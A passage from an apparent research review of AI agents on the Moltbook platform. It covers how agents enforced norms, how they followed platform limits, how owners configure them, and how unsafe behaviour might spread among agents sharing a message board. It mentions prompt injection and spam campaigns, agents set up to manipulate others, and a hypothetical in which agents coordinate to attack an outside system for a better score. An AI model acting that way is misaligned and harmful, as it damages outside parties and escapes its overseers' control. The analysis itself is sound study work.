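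The complaints show that agents can object to a problem. But there was only about one complaint for every 2,000 token posts, and nothing indicates that the complaints reduced the number of these posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforced norms. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote. These findings are compatible if enforcement means penalising a post, because agents sometimes said that a post was unwelcome but almost never used downvotes, their only way to penalise it.

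Agents followed the platform's own rules more reliably, though not always. On 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments on their first day, and the average number of first-day actions fell by 88%. The instructions also asked agents to upvote good posts, but this had little effect. After the request became a step in the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

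Zerhoudi and colleagues also overstate the effect of a ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community, crediting it with an 83% fall in such posts. The share of posts about cryptocurrency fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so total posting in the community must have fallen by about 80% at the same time. Later in the month, after other rules had changed, the share rose to 53%.

### The people behind the agents

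It is often unclear whether a harmful post on Moltbook reflects the model or its owner. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and can configure it to manipulate others or send spam. Some people also got around the platform's checks and ran spam and prompt injection campaigns themselves. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) warns that nobody can fully verify how independently the agents act.

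Public profiles reveal little about these private instructions. Feng and colleagues compared agents' posts with the interests stated in their profiles. They set the threshold so that 5% of random pairings would count as a match, and only 5.8% of posts matched. Either the agents largely ignore their stated interests, or other instructions matter more. As on Chirper.ai, this makes it hard to tell whether abuse spreads, because without the private instructions researchers can't distinguish an agent that became hostile from one that was set up to be hostile.

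### Agents that share a message board

Agents that work on the same task and read each other's messages could influence each other much more directly than agents on a platform where most comments go unanswered. Reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through message boards in July 2026 prompted Wu and colleagues to propose their epidemic model. But even an exact count of the agents that took part in a harmful action wouldn't show how much they had influenced each other.

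Suppose 1,000 agents take the same test and can all write to a shared board, and 600 of them join an attack on an outside system. They might share a motive, such as getting a better score. In that case, any of them could have attacked with or without encouragement from others.

The messages could have increased participation by informing agents that were already willing to attack, or by making unwilling agents willing. Only the second would be a spread of unsafe behaviour in the sense of the epidemic models, though the result is the same for the victim. The total of 600 doesn't distinguish between the two, and neither do the 400 agents that stayed out, since some may have read the messages and declined while others never saw them. A better measure would compare each agent's plans just before it read about the attack with its actions afterwards, and compare both with those of agents that had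 the same task but hadn't read about the attack.
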